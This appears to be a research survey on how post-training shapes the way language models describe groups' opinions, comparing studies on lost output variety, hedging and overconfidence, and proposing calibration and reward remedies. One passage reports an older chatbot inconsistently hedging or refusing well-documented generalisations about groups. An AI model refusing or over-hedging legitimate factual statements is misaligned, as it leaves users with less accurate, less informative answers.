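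*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) suggests that post-training affects the size of group differences more than their direction. The paper measured how many of 141 group differences in survey answers each model reproduced. Post-training clearly changed this share only for Llama 3.1, which gained 16 points. The other six changes ranged from −3.5 to +7.4 points and could have been due to chance. Neither base nor post-trained models came close to 95%, the rate at which one half of the human respondents reproduced the other half's differences.

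#### Less variety could explain the wider gaps

Grief-Albert and colleagues offer two explanations for the change. A post-trained model may act as an assistant that is playing a Democrat, and so produce a stereotype. Or post-training may raise the probability of whichever answer was already most likely.

The second explanation could account for the wider gaps without any stereotyping. Suppose a base model gives "too high" as the answer 60% of the time for Republicans and 49% of the time for Democrats, and post-training squares the odds of that answer:

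new share = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

Squaring the odds raises the Republican figure to 69% and lowers the Democratic figure to 48%, so the gap grows from 11 points to 21. Squaring roughly doubles any small gap between figures near 50%. If both figures were far above 50%, it would push both toward 100% and could narrow the gap.

### Supervised fine-tuning and lost variety

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model trains on prompts paired with good answers written by people or other models. A prompt may have many good answers, but the training data typically includes one or a few.

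Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much answers to the same prompt differed in meaning after each training stage of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers publish the intermediate checkpoints. They generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks. The Think version is trained to reason at length before it answers, the Instruct version answers directly, and the RL-Zero versions go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety in meaning.

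| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended up with about the same variety but lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the training data, since two models wrote all of Think's example answers while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. But Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and restored some of the variety, so Instruct's −38% combines a large loss with a partial recovery.

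The loss was especially large on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, where Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. The models still varied their wording, so someone skimming the answers might not notice that they had similar meanings.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used a much simpler test, with prompts that asked for one word from a category, such as a tree. It measured how often each checkpoint gave the answer most popular among 105 chat models. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the share rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after SFT, then changed little after preference training (58%) and reinforcement learning (57%).

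Part of that jump comes from learning to answer at all, since a base model may respond to "Name a tree" with unrelated text. So Parikh also compared the probabilities the models gave to a short list of popular answers. The 32B base model already ranked the most popular one first in 68% of the categories. SFT left this figure unchanged but raised the popular answer's share of the probability from 44% to 58%. This fits the idea that training strengthens preferences a base model already has.

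*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also found that answers to the same prompt were already close to paraphrases of each other after SFT, before any preference training. It leaves open whether SFT creates this similarity or reveals something already in the base model.

Other studies attribute more of the loss of variety to preference training. Karouzos and colleagues cite Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), who found the steepest drop at that stage when models wrote stories, and Parikh cites a study that traced the sameness of a model's answers to it. The studies measure different things, from single words to the meaning of whole answers, and the models' developers used different data. The stage that removes the most variety in one model is therefore a poor guide to which stage does so in another.

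*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 25 features of their writing, such as sentence grammar, lists and opening phrases. In two post-training pipelines, the stylistic habits that distinguished a model from others also emerged early, during SFT, and preference training then strengthened some and weakened others. A habit of writing "Catholics believe" instead of "most Catholics believe" might form in the same way, but none of the 25 features isolates quantifiers.

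### When the training answers lean one way

In a controlled experiment, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*) fine-tuned three base models on answers to OpinionQA survey questions. They chose questions on which the majority answers of two groups differed, including 200 that divided the political parties. They varied the share of training answers that matched the first group's majority from 0% to 100%, and the rest matched the second group's.

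If 70% of the training answers match one group, a model that reproduced the mix would side with that group on 70% of the questions where it sided with either. On questions that the training covered, the models sided with the more common group more often than that. The result also held when Liu and colleagues used the models' full answer probabilities, so it wasn't just due to counting each model's top answer.

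Amplification was strong after SFT alone and when training ended with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to give a preferred answer more probability than a rejected one. It was weakest when training ended with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because their reinforcement learning method generates several answers and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it has little to learn from once nearly all the answers are the same.

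The experiment shows how a view that makes up 30% of the training answers can make up less than 30% of a model's answers. It doesn't show what a model would claim about Democrats, because the models were giving their own answers. Every training example gave a group's majority answer, so the data left out disagreement within each group.

When the models reasoned before answering, the results came close to the training mix. But reasoning doesn't generally restore variety. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off Think's reasoning, its answers were no more varied, and Parikh found that 22 of 25 models gave more conventional one-word answers when they reasoned.

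### Preference training can discourage hedges or encourage them

In preference training, people or models compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then train the chat model to produce answers that score highly. DPO uses the same choices without a separate reward model. A common formula turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

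P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An early study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), found that an open reward model penalized hedges. The model scored questions about capital cities paired with the openings of possible answers. Plain openings such as "It's" averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86. Under the logistic formula that converts reward scores into preferences, a plain opening with the average score would beat an average hedged one 99.7% of the time.

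The human choices used to train such reward models also favored plain answers over hedged ones, but much less strongly. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the answers that people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, people preferred hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model may have exaggerated a mild human preference, but the two tests are not equivalent. People compared whole answers, which could differ in many other ways, while the reward model scored text that contained little besides the hedge.

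Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. In the GPT-3 family, the base and fine-tuned models used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the preference-trained model did the reverse. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal between its base and chat models. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

In a newer test on text, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that the bias against hedges had persisted. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers on general knowledge, reasoning and math. All five reward models they tested, including a leading one and the older model from the capital-city test, preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers with the hedge. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking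 it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

Reward models can also favor particular claims about groups. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven reward models questions with too little information to answer, such as which of two people of different religions had committed a crime. Some tended to prefer the stereotyped answer, while others tended to prefer "unknown". A chat model trained with a reward model that prefers stereotyped answers could learn to make unsupported claims about groups, however it words them.

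#### When a model is the judge

Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues reported the opposite effect in models that describe images, in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026). They added hedges to 96 answers, for example changing "there is" to "there appears to be", and inserted stock phrases such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Three judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, all gave the altered answers higher scores, although the claims about the image were the same.

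In an existing set of comparisons judged by models, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After DPO on these comparisons, the image-description model LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedges as before, and it used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often. The test of the judges can't separate the effect of hedges from that of the stock phrases.

The task may explain the difference. A judge checking an image description looks for false details, and "there appears to be a dog" is harder to fault than "there is a dog" when the image has no dog. A trivia question has one short answer, so a hedge adds nothing that a rater can use. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a training method for image captions, limits hedges such as "possibly" and "might be". The limit depends on the caption's length, and each hedge beyond it cuts the reward by about 10%, with five extra hedges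 reducing it by 39%.

How preference training affects hedging depends on what the judge rewards. A judge that penalizes false statements but not vague ones will encourage vagueness.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In the last stage, a model generates answers to problems, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right answers more likely. The problems are mostly math, code and instructions with checkable results, so any effect on claims about groups is probably a side effect.

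RL-Zero's 93% shows that this kind of training can leave most of a model's variety intact, but the effect depends on the task and on earlier training. On a set of school math problems, the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3's Instruct version removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's, because the reward favored one dominant way of solving them.

Marking answers right or wrong would be a bad way to teach a model about group opinion, because a model rewarded for matching one person's answer at a time learns to give the majority's answer and leave out the minority's.

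Together, the post-training stages can make a model much more certain of its wrong answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with an average per-token probability of at least 95%. The post-trained models each gave between 560 and 2,061, 10 to 35 times as many. Accuracy fell by only 8 to 11 percentage points after post-training, far too little to explain the increase.

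Chat formatting accounted for some of the effect. Mistral 7B made 63 of these errors as a base model and 1,630 after post-training. The post-trained model made 864 without the chat format. Huang and colleagues also followed a version of Llama 3.1 8B through each training stage. SFT made the model more decisive between possible answers, and preference training widened the lead of its top answer, including when that answer was wrong.

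This confidence is the probability the model assigns to an answer. It matters most for emulation, since a model that assigns 95% of the probability to one answer will give that answer for nearly every Catholic it simulates. It is weak evidence of whether the model would write "some Catholics" or "most Catholics" in an essay.

### The effect on "some" and "most" is unknown

Nearly all of this evidence on hedging is about confidence hedges, such as "I think" and "appears to be". A reward model that scores answers lower for "I think" may not do so for "some", because "some Catholics support the policy" is a direct statement. No published study appears to have measured how the use of quantity hedges, such as "some", changes across the stages of training.

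Training could increase either overclaiming or hedging. Raters who like direct answers may prefer "Catholics support the policy" to "about six in ten Catholics support the policy", and ChatGPT-5 has given directness as a reason for choosing bare generics. But developers also train models to avoid stereotypes, which could encourage "some Catholics". Models are stricter about generics that describe people than about other generics, although nobody has shown which stage of training causes this. A fact-checking judge might also encourage "some", because "some Catholics hold this view" is true for almost any view.

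As a quick first test, a tester could have reward models score the same claim in different wordings. For a view that 57% of Catholics hold, the wordings could be "Catholics", "some Catholics", "most Catholics" and "57% of Catholics". The tester would repeat this for views that 20% and 90% of Catholics hold. With a good reward model, the highest-scoring quantifier would change as the share changed. If "Catholics" with no quantifier always scored highest, training on those scores would probably increase overclaiming.

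#### An experiment with every checkpoint

The fuller experiment would put the same questions to every checkpoint of an open model, such as Olmo 3. At each one, the tester would collect an estimate of the percentage and, in a separate conversation, an ordinary answer in the model's own words. Readers would then say what share each claim in the ordinary answers conveys. The signed error of a claim splits into two parts:

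signed error = (share readers infer − model's estimate) + (model's estimate − survey share)

The first part is the wording error and the second is the knowledge error. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of a group hold a view (all the numbers are invented):

| Checkpoint | Model's estimate | Share readers infer | Knowledge error | Wording error | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 70% | −10 | +20 | +10 |
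| After supervised fine-tuning | 56% | 75% | −4 | +19 | +15 |
| After preference training | 58% | 88% | −2 | +30 | +28 |
| After reinforcement learning | 59% | 87% | −1 | +28 | +27 |

Overclaiming nearly triples over the course of training, mostly during preference training. The estimates improve at every stage, so a tester who collected only estimates would wrongly conclude that training was solving the problem.

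Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the tester could present each question as part of an interview or a question-and-answer page and let the model continue the text. The tester should use both this format and the usual chat format for later checkpoints, as in Huang and colleagues' comparison, to separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt. The tester should also report how many claims each checkpoint makes per answer and how often it uses each quantifier. Otherwise, a model that stops making claims about groups would look the same as one that words them better.

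Olmo 3's Instruct version starts from the fine-tuned Think model, so comparing it directly with the base model would combine the effects of two rounds of training. Testing more than one model size would also help. In Parikh's census, SFT raised the share of popular answers by 31 points in the 32B Olmo model but by only 12 points in the 7B one.

Comparing checkpoints shows when a change happens but not what caused it. Finding the cause requires repeating a training stage with different data, as Liu and colleagues did with opinions. For preference training, a researcher could remove the comparisons in which the chosen and rejected answers use different quantifiers, retrain the model, and check whether the wording error still grows.

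## Reduce the error

An overclaim can come from a wrong percentage or from a word that doesn't fit the percentage, and few remedies address both. This table lists the remedies roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

| Remedy | What it requires | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a survey | A search tool | Wrong or outdated percentages |
| Estimate the share, then choose the word | A longer prompt | Words that don't fit what the model knows |
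| Adjust the model's percentages with a formula | A few survey results | Percentages that are consistently too extreme |
| Fine-tune on survey results | Thousands of questions and access to the model's weights | Wrong percentages |
| Reinforcement learning with a proper score | Many individual answers and more computing | Overconfident percentages |
| Train the model to sample from a stated distribution | Target distributions and access to the weights | Simulated groups with too little variety |
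| Reward words by what readers infer from them | Survey results and readers' percentages | Words that don't fit the survey |

Warning the model takes less effort than any of these methods but is unreliable. Explaining the bias reduced exaggeration in only some of the models that Jeoung and colleagues tested. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, asking for accuracy made most models' science summaries broader.

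### Look up the share, or estimate it first

If a good survey exists, the model should use it. Bang and colleagues' tests suggest that a model's own estimate is usually only as accurate as a survey of fewer than 100 people, and a national poll usually includes several hundred Republicans. Like a tester, the model has to check that the survey matches the question, the group and the date, and avoid opt-in polls when estimating how common a rare view is.

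Take two sentences from the invented answer about taxes:

> Nearly all Republicans think their federal income tax is too high. Democrats do not.

With Gallup's figures, they become:

> In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 60% of Republicans said their federal income tax was too high, as did 49% of Democrats.

The new version is nine words longer. The percentages show readers how many people in each party agree, and the date lets them consider that opinion may have changed since. The figure for Democrats matters too, because a reader who saw only the 60% might assume that few Democrats agreed. In a speech or an essay, "about six in ten Republicans and half of Democrats" would work nearly as well.

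If no survey is available, the model can estimate the share of the group that holds the belief before it writes the sentence. Suppose it estimates 58%, and readers take "some" to mean 30%, "many" 60%, "most" 75% and "all" 95%, as in the scoring example. "Many" is the closest of the four words, and "nearly six in ten" is even closer.

No published study appears to have tested whether models describe a group's beliefs more accurately if they estimate the percentage first. It might help, because models state percentages better than they simulate people. But on Grief-Albert and colleagues' economic questions, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates still put about one person in seven under the wrong answer. With errors that large, the true share could be below half when the model estimates 58%, so the model should write "probably a little over half".

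### Adjust the percentages with a few survey results

If a model's percentages are wrong in a consistent way, a developer can correct them without retraining the model. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) fitted a regression to predict each answer's share in a survey from the share the model gave it. The paper then applied the regression to the model's shares on new questions and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

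A straight line shows the idea, with invented numbers:

corrected share = 20% + 0.6 × stated share

A stated split of 95% to 5% becomes 77% to 23%. This adjustment helps if the model usually exaggerates majorities, but it makes the estimate too low when the majority really is 95%.

Kambhatla and colleagues tested 15 models on 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and a global survey about science and health. Their score is 100% when the model's shares match the survey's and falls as the Wasserstein distance between the two grows. The table compares the percentages that models state with counts of their answers to five paraphrases of each question.

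| Model | Stated percentages | After correction | Counted answers | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 61.1 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.5 | 84.3 | 57.1 | 84.9 |
| Mistral Large | 82.4 | 85.1 | 63.6 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 78.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 70.6 | 83.8 | 69.2 | 83.6 |

Correcting the stated percentages improved them by 13 points for OLMo 2 but by only 1 point for Claude 3.5, whose percentages needed little correction. Claude's counted answers improved by 24 points.

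One to ten survey results were usually enough to fit the regression, where each result gives one group's shares for one question. With five results instead of the full training set, no group's score fell by more than 2.4 points. The regression needs little data because it only estimates how far to shrink or stretch a number.

However, for stated percentages on the World Values Survey, Claude, Llama and Mistral all scored exactly 80.3 after correction, so the regression may have flattened their different answers into nearly the same distribution. The prompts for these scores also didn't name a group, so each model gave a single set of shares for all groups. Averaged over the five models, the correction raised the score for Western Africa from 80.6 to 89.4 but lowered it for Australia and New Zealand from 85.6 to 82.6. A developer who uses this method should check that the corrected figures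 still differ between groups.

### Fine-tune on survey results

Fine-tuning can teach a model things that a formula can't, such as which groups favor which policies. Suh and colleagues trained four base models on SubPOP's roughly 70,000 pairs of a group and its answers to a question. For each pair, training compared the model's probability for each answer with the survey share:

loss = Σ survey share × log(survey share / model's share)

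This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match. If a survey finds a 60/40 split, a model that predicts 70/30 has a loss of 0.02, while one that predicts 95/5 has a loss of 0.56. The second loss is larger mainly because the model gave the minority 5% instead of 40%.

The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the survey, with all answer scales set to a common length. Neither test set shared questions with the training data, and the General Social Survey comes from a different organization.

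| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal shares | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.208 |

By these averages, fine-tuning reduced the distance on OpinionQA by 32–40%, slightly less than the 32–46% that Suh and colleagues report. The remaining distance was about three times what resampling the survey's respondents would produce.

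The gains extended to groups absent from training. SubPOP's training data had no age groups, yet the distance for people aged 18–29 fell from 0.185 to 0.096 in the smallest model. Training also included only the least and most educated groups, but the model's predictions for the levels in between followed the real pattern, in which people with similar education give similar answers. Before training, naming the education level in the prompt did not produce this pattern.

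A quarter of the data produced about three-quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral's distance on OpinionQA to 0.07.

These results are probabilities of answer letters, so they show what the models learned about groups but little about how the models would write. Opinions also change, so a developer would have to repeat the training as new surveys came out.

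### Reward the true share, not the likeliest answer

Rewarding a model for matching one person's answer at a time teaches it to leave out the minority. Instead, the model can state a percentage and receive a reward of 1 minus the squared error (the Brier score). The table compares the two rewards when 60% of a group agree with a policy.

| Chance of answering "agree", or percentage stated | Average reward for matching a member | Average reward for the stated percentage |
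|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The matching reward is highest at 100%, even if only 51% of the group agrees. The reward for the stated percentage is highest when that percentage equals the true share.

A system can get better at predicting a group's most common answer while getting worse at predicting how the group's answers are distributed. Suh and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism, which combines models fine-tuned on text from different communities. It missed the most common answer in 56% of cases, compared with 73% for prompting alone. Yet on OpinionQA, its predicted distribution was 0.285 away from the survey's, much farther than a prediction that gives every answer an equal share.

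*SanSi* (2026) corrects the matching reward for a model that chooses among fixed options by subtracting the probability that the model gave to its answer. If 60% of a group agree and the model says "agree" 95% of the time, the average reward is 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35 for "agree" and 0.40 − 0.05 = +0.35 for "disagree". Training therefore makes "disagree" more common until the model's probabilities match the group's.

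#### Learning shares from single answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, used the squared-error reward to train models that judge pairs of answers. The model states the probability p that a person would prefer answer B, and then receives

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if one sampled judge preferred B and 0 otherwise. They prove that the best strategy is to state the true share of judges who prefer B. For claims about groups, y could be one respondent's answer to a survey question, so training wouldn't require the group's percentages.

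The table shows the mean squared error of the stated shares.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability, no training | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Token probabilities, adjusted with one fitted number | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning, log score | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| Reinforcement learning, squared error | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Squared error worked best for both models. Reinforcement learning used one judgment on each of 50,000 pairs, while supervised fine-tuning used ten on each of 5,000, so a wider range of pairs probably helped more than a more precise share for each pair. For Gemma, adjusting the token probabilities with a single number did almost as well with far less computation.

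Nearly all the judgments came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas, and simulated people usually disagree too little. The trained models may therefore have learned shares that are more lopsided than real people's. A test on human judgments counted only agreement with the majority, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

#### Reasoning over several answers

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a reward for models that give one answer and a confidence q. The model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses the squared error of q. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended this to several answers with a confidence for each:

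reward = number of correct answers − average squared error of the confidences

On a set of medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, the calibration error of the model's first answer was 0.34 after ordinary right-or-wrong training, 0.02 with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and 0.01 with the version for several answers. In a separate comparison without confidences, the model trained on several answers gave about eight different diagnoses in 30 attempts, compared with four for the model trained on one. But with the confidence rewards, the model trained on several answers got its first answer right less often, 43% of the time compared with 55% for the model trained on one.

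On trivia questions with missing information, the model's confidences tended to add up to 1 even though the right answer was on its list less than 30% of the time. This wouldn't be a problem on a survey question that lists every possible answer, because the shares must add up to 1. But Puri and colleagues tested the method on diagnosis, trivia and code, so it is a reasonable guess that it would also help with opinions.

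*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) sets up a similar problem with survey data. Each prompt describes a respondent, who can belong to more than one group, such as Republicans and women. Scoring these overlapping groups together could discourage a problem seen in earlier models, whose figures for a population changed with how finely the tester divided it.

### Train a model to sample what it states

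*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) addresses failures of emulation, in which a model has the right shares but the group members it simulates don't match them. In the paper, a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, gave heads a 68% chance when the coin's chance of heads was given in the prompt as 0.5%.

The obvious solution is to generate a batch of answers, compare it with the target distribution, and give every answer in the batch the same score. This fails because common reinforcement learning methods compare each answer's reward with the batch average. If all the rewards are equal, the model learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues give each answer its own reward:

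reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers in the batch)

Suppose the target is 60% "too high" and 40% "about right", and a batch of ten contains nine "too high" and one "about right". For each "too high", eight of the other nine answers are the same, so the reward is 2 × (0.6 − 0.89) = −0.58. The single "about right" matches none of the others, so it gets a reward of 2 × (0.4 − 0) = +0.8. The next batch will probably contain more "about right" answers. *SanSi* uses a similar rule, but with the model's stated probability instead of a count of answers.

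Arabi and colleagues trained the model on drawing balls from urns and on GlobalOpinionQA questions with the national shares in the prompt. They measured how much the distance from the target exceeded what chance would produce. Training removed 80–92% of this excess on new prompts of both kinds, and 61–72% on Meister and colleagues' survey of book preferences, a task not used in training. When the prompt left out the shares and the model had to infer them, training still removed 56–69%.

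The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 2.1 points. In a related experiment on mathematical distributions, supervised training on the target shares lowered the general knowledge score by 10 points and the score on an instruction-following test by 23. The new reward left both scores nearly unchanged.

This method would help someone who simulates survey respondents, but it would help much less with an essay about Catholics, where the model writes one description of the group.

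### A reward for the choice of word

None of these methods trains a model to choose between "some", "many" and "most", and no published work appears to do so. Band and colleagues' training on readers' forecasts comes closest, but it concerns confidence. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) offers another precedent by rewarding a speaker model when a listener model can recover the correct answer from the speaker's output.

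For quantifiers, the listener could read a sentence and state what percentage of the group holds the view. The reward would be the improvement over what readers guess without any claim:

reward = (g − p)² − (r − p)²

Here p is the survey share, g is the reader's guess before seeing the sentence, and r is the share the reader infers from it. A sentence that brings the reader closer to the truth earns a positive reward, a misleading one earns a negative reward, and silence earns zero. If readers guess 50% without a claim and interpret the four words as before, the rewards are:

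| Survey share | "Some" | "Many" | "Most" | "All" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.080 | −0.070 | −0.213 | −0.473 |
| 57% | −0.068 | +0.004 | −0.028 | −0.140 |
| 80% | −0.160 | +0.050 | +0.088 | +0.068 |

The best word depends on what share of the group holds the view, so always writing "some" would lose points on popular views. When the share is 57%, even the best word gains almost no points, because a guess of 50% was already close. Writing "57%" would gain slightly more.

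Using a model as the reader would make this affordable, but as in scoring, the developer would need to correct its readings using human ones and hide the topic from it. The developer should also choose which views the model being trained has to describe, because otherwise it could earn rewards by writing only about views that nearly everyone or nearly no one holds.

### What hedging costs

Training against overclaims could make a model avoid useful statements about groups. In *How should AI talk about us?* (*AI & Society*), the philosopher Zhu (2026) examined how ChatGPT-3.5 handled generics about social groups. The model hedged or refused them inconsistently, including some that reflect patterns Zhu considers well documented, such as "women are more likely to get attacked while walking alone at night". Zhu argues that this makes answers less accurate and informative and can hide important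 facts about society.

ChatGPT-3.5 is an old model, and models are clearly not always too cautious. *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts* (2026) found that models' texts were more generic than people's. A model could refuse generics on sensitive topics and use them freely elsewhere.

The linguist Liberman (2022) argues in *Generic Plurals Considered Harmful* that generics encourage people to think of a distribution as a single point. "Democrats favor the policy" omits the Democrats who don't. Other critics argue that generics also make a trait seem part of a group's nature. In a 2012 experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, adults and children read about an invented people called Zarpies. Those who read "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" were more likely than those who read "this Zarpie sleeps in tall trees" to treat the group's traits as inborn.

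Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues question whether generics are to blame in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*. Comparing "Zarpies" with "this Zarpie" doesn't show that "most Zarpies" would be any better. Hoicka and colleagues (2021) compared generics with words like "most" and found that both led people to expect the trait in a new Zarpie, but neither made them treat it as inborn. Noyes and Keil (2019) found that generics suggested an inborn nature when they described biological traits, but not reliably when they described cultural ones, such as a religious belief about food.

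For claims about opinions, this weakens the argument that generics make group traits seem inborn, but it doesn't answer the objection about distributions. Replacing "Democrats" with "most Democrats" may do little to reduce stereotyping, but it at least commits the writer to the claim that more than half of Democrats hold the opinion.

Zhu proposes allowing chatbots to use generics about groups if they clarify the claim's scope and how interchangeable the group's members are. For example, a model could write "Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call their income tax too high, though about half of Democrats do too." This keeps the comparison that makes generics useful and corrects the impression that the parties are opposites.

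A model can also ask what the user means. If a user asks about Catholics, the model might ask whether they mean everyone who identifies as Catholic or only those who attend Mass. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) treats asking for information, hedging and revising an answer as skills that developers can train and test.

### Check that the model hasn't just become vague

After applying a remedy, a tester should put the same questions to the old and new models. Suppose a survey finds that 20% of a group holds one view, 40% a second, 60% a third and 90% a fourth. The old model describes these shares as "many", "most", "all" and "all". After one remedy, the model writes "some", "some", "many" and "most". After another, it writes "some" every time, and after a third, it declines to answer, which leaves readers guessing 50%.

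| Model | Overclaiming per view | Underclaiming per view | Average avoidable error | Gap readers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 28.8 points | 0 | 0.102 | 27.5 points |
| Better wording | 2.5 points | 6.3 points | 0.011 | 37.5 points |
| "Some" every time | 2.5 points | 25 points | 0.118 | 0 |
| No claims | 10 points | 12.5 points | 0.068 | 0 |

The last column is the average share readers infer for the two more popular views minus the average for the two less popular ones. The real gap is 45 points.

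A test that measured only overclaiming would rate better wording and constant "some" as equally good. On avoidable error, constant "some" scores worse than even the old model. The model that makes no claims scores better than the old model, because silence misleads readers less than the old model's exaggerations did. Its flaw appears in the gap, which shows that readers learn nothing from this model about which views are popular.

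Another warning sign is a total squared error that stays close to 0.25 on both popular and unpopular views, because a new model with that score is probably no longer giving useful estimates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a forecaster who always predicts 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. Here, a model that always answers 50% gets exactly that score when we add the disagreement within the group, which averages 0.183, back to its error.

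The tester should run the same comparison between groups, because a model can also become vague by describing every group alike. If Republicans and Democrats differ by 11 points in the survey and readers of the new answers see no difference, the correction has removed a real difference along with the exaggeration. The tester should use questions from surveys that the developer didn't use for training or correction, and count refusals and claims per answer for both models.
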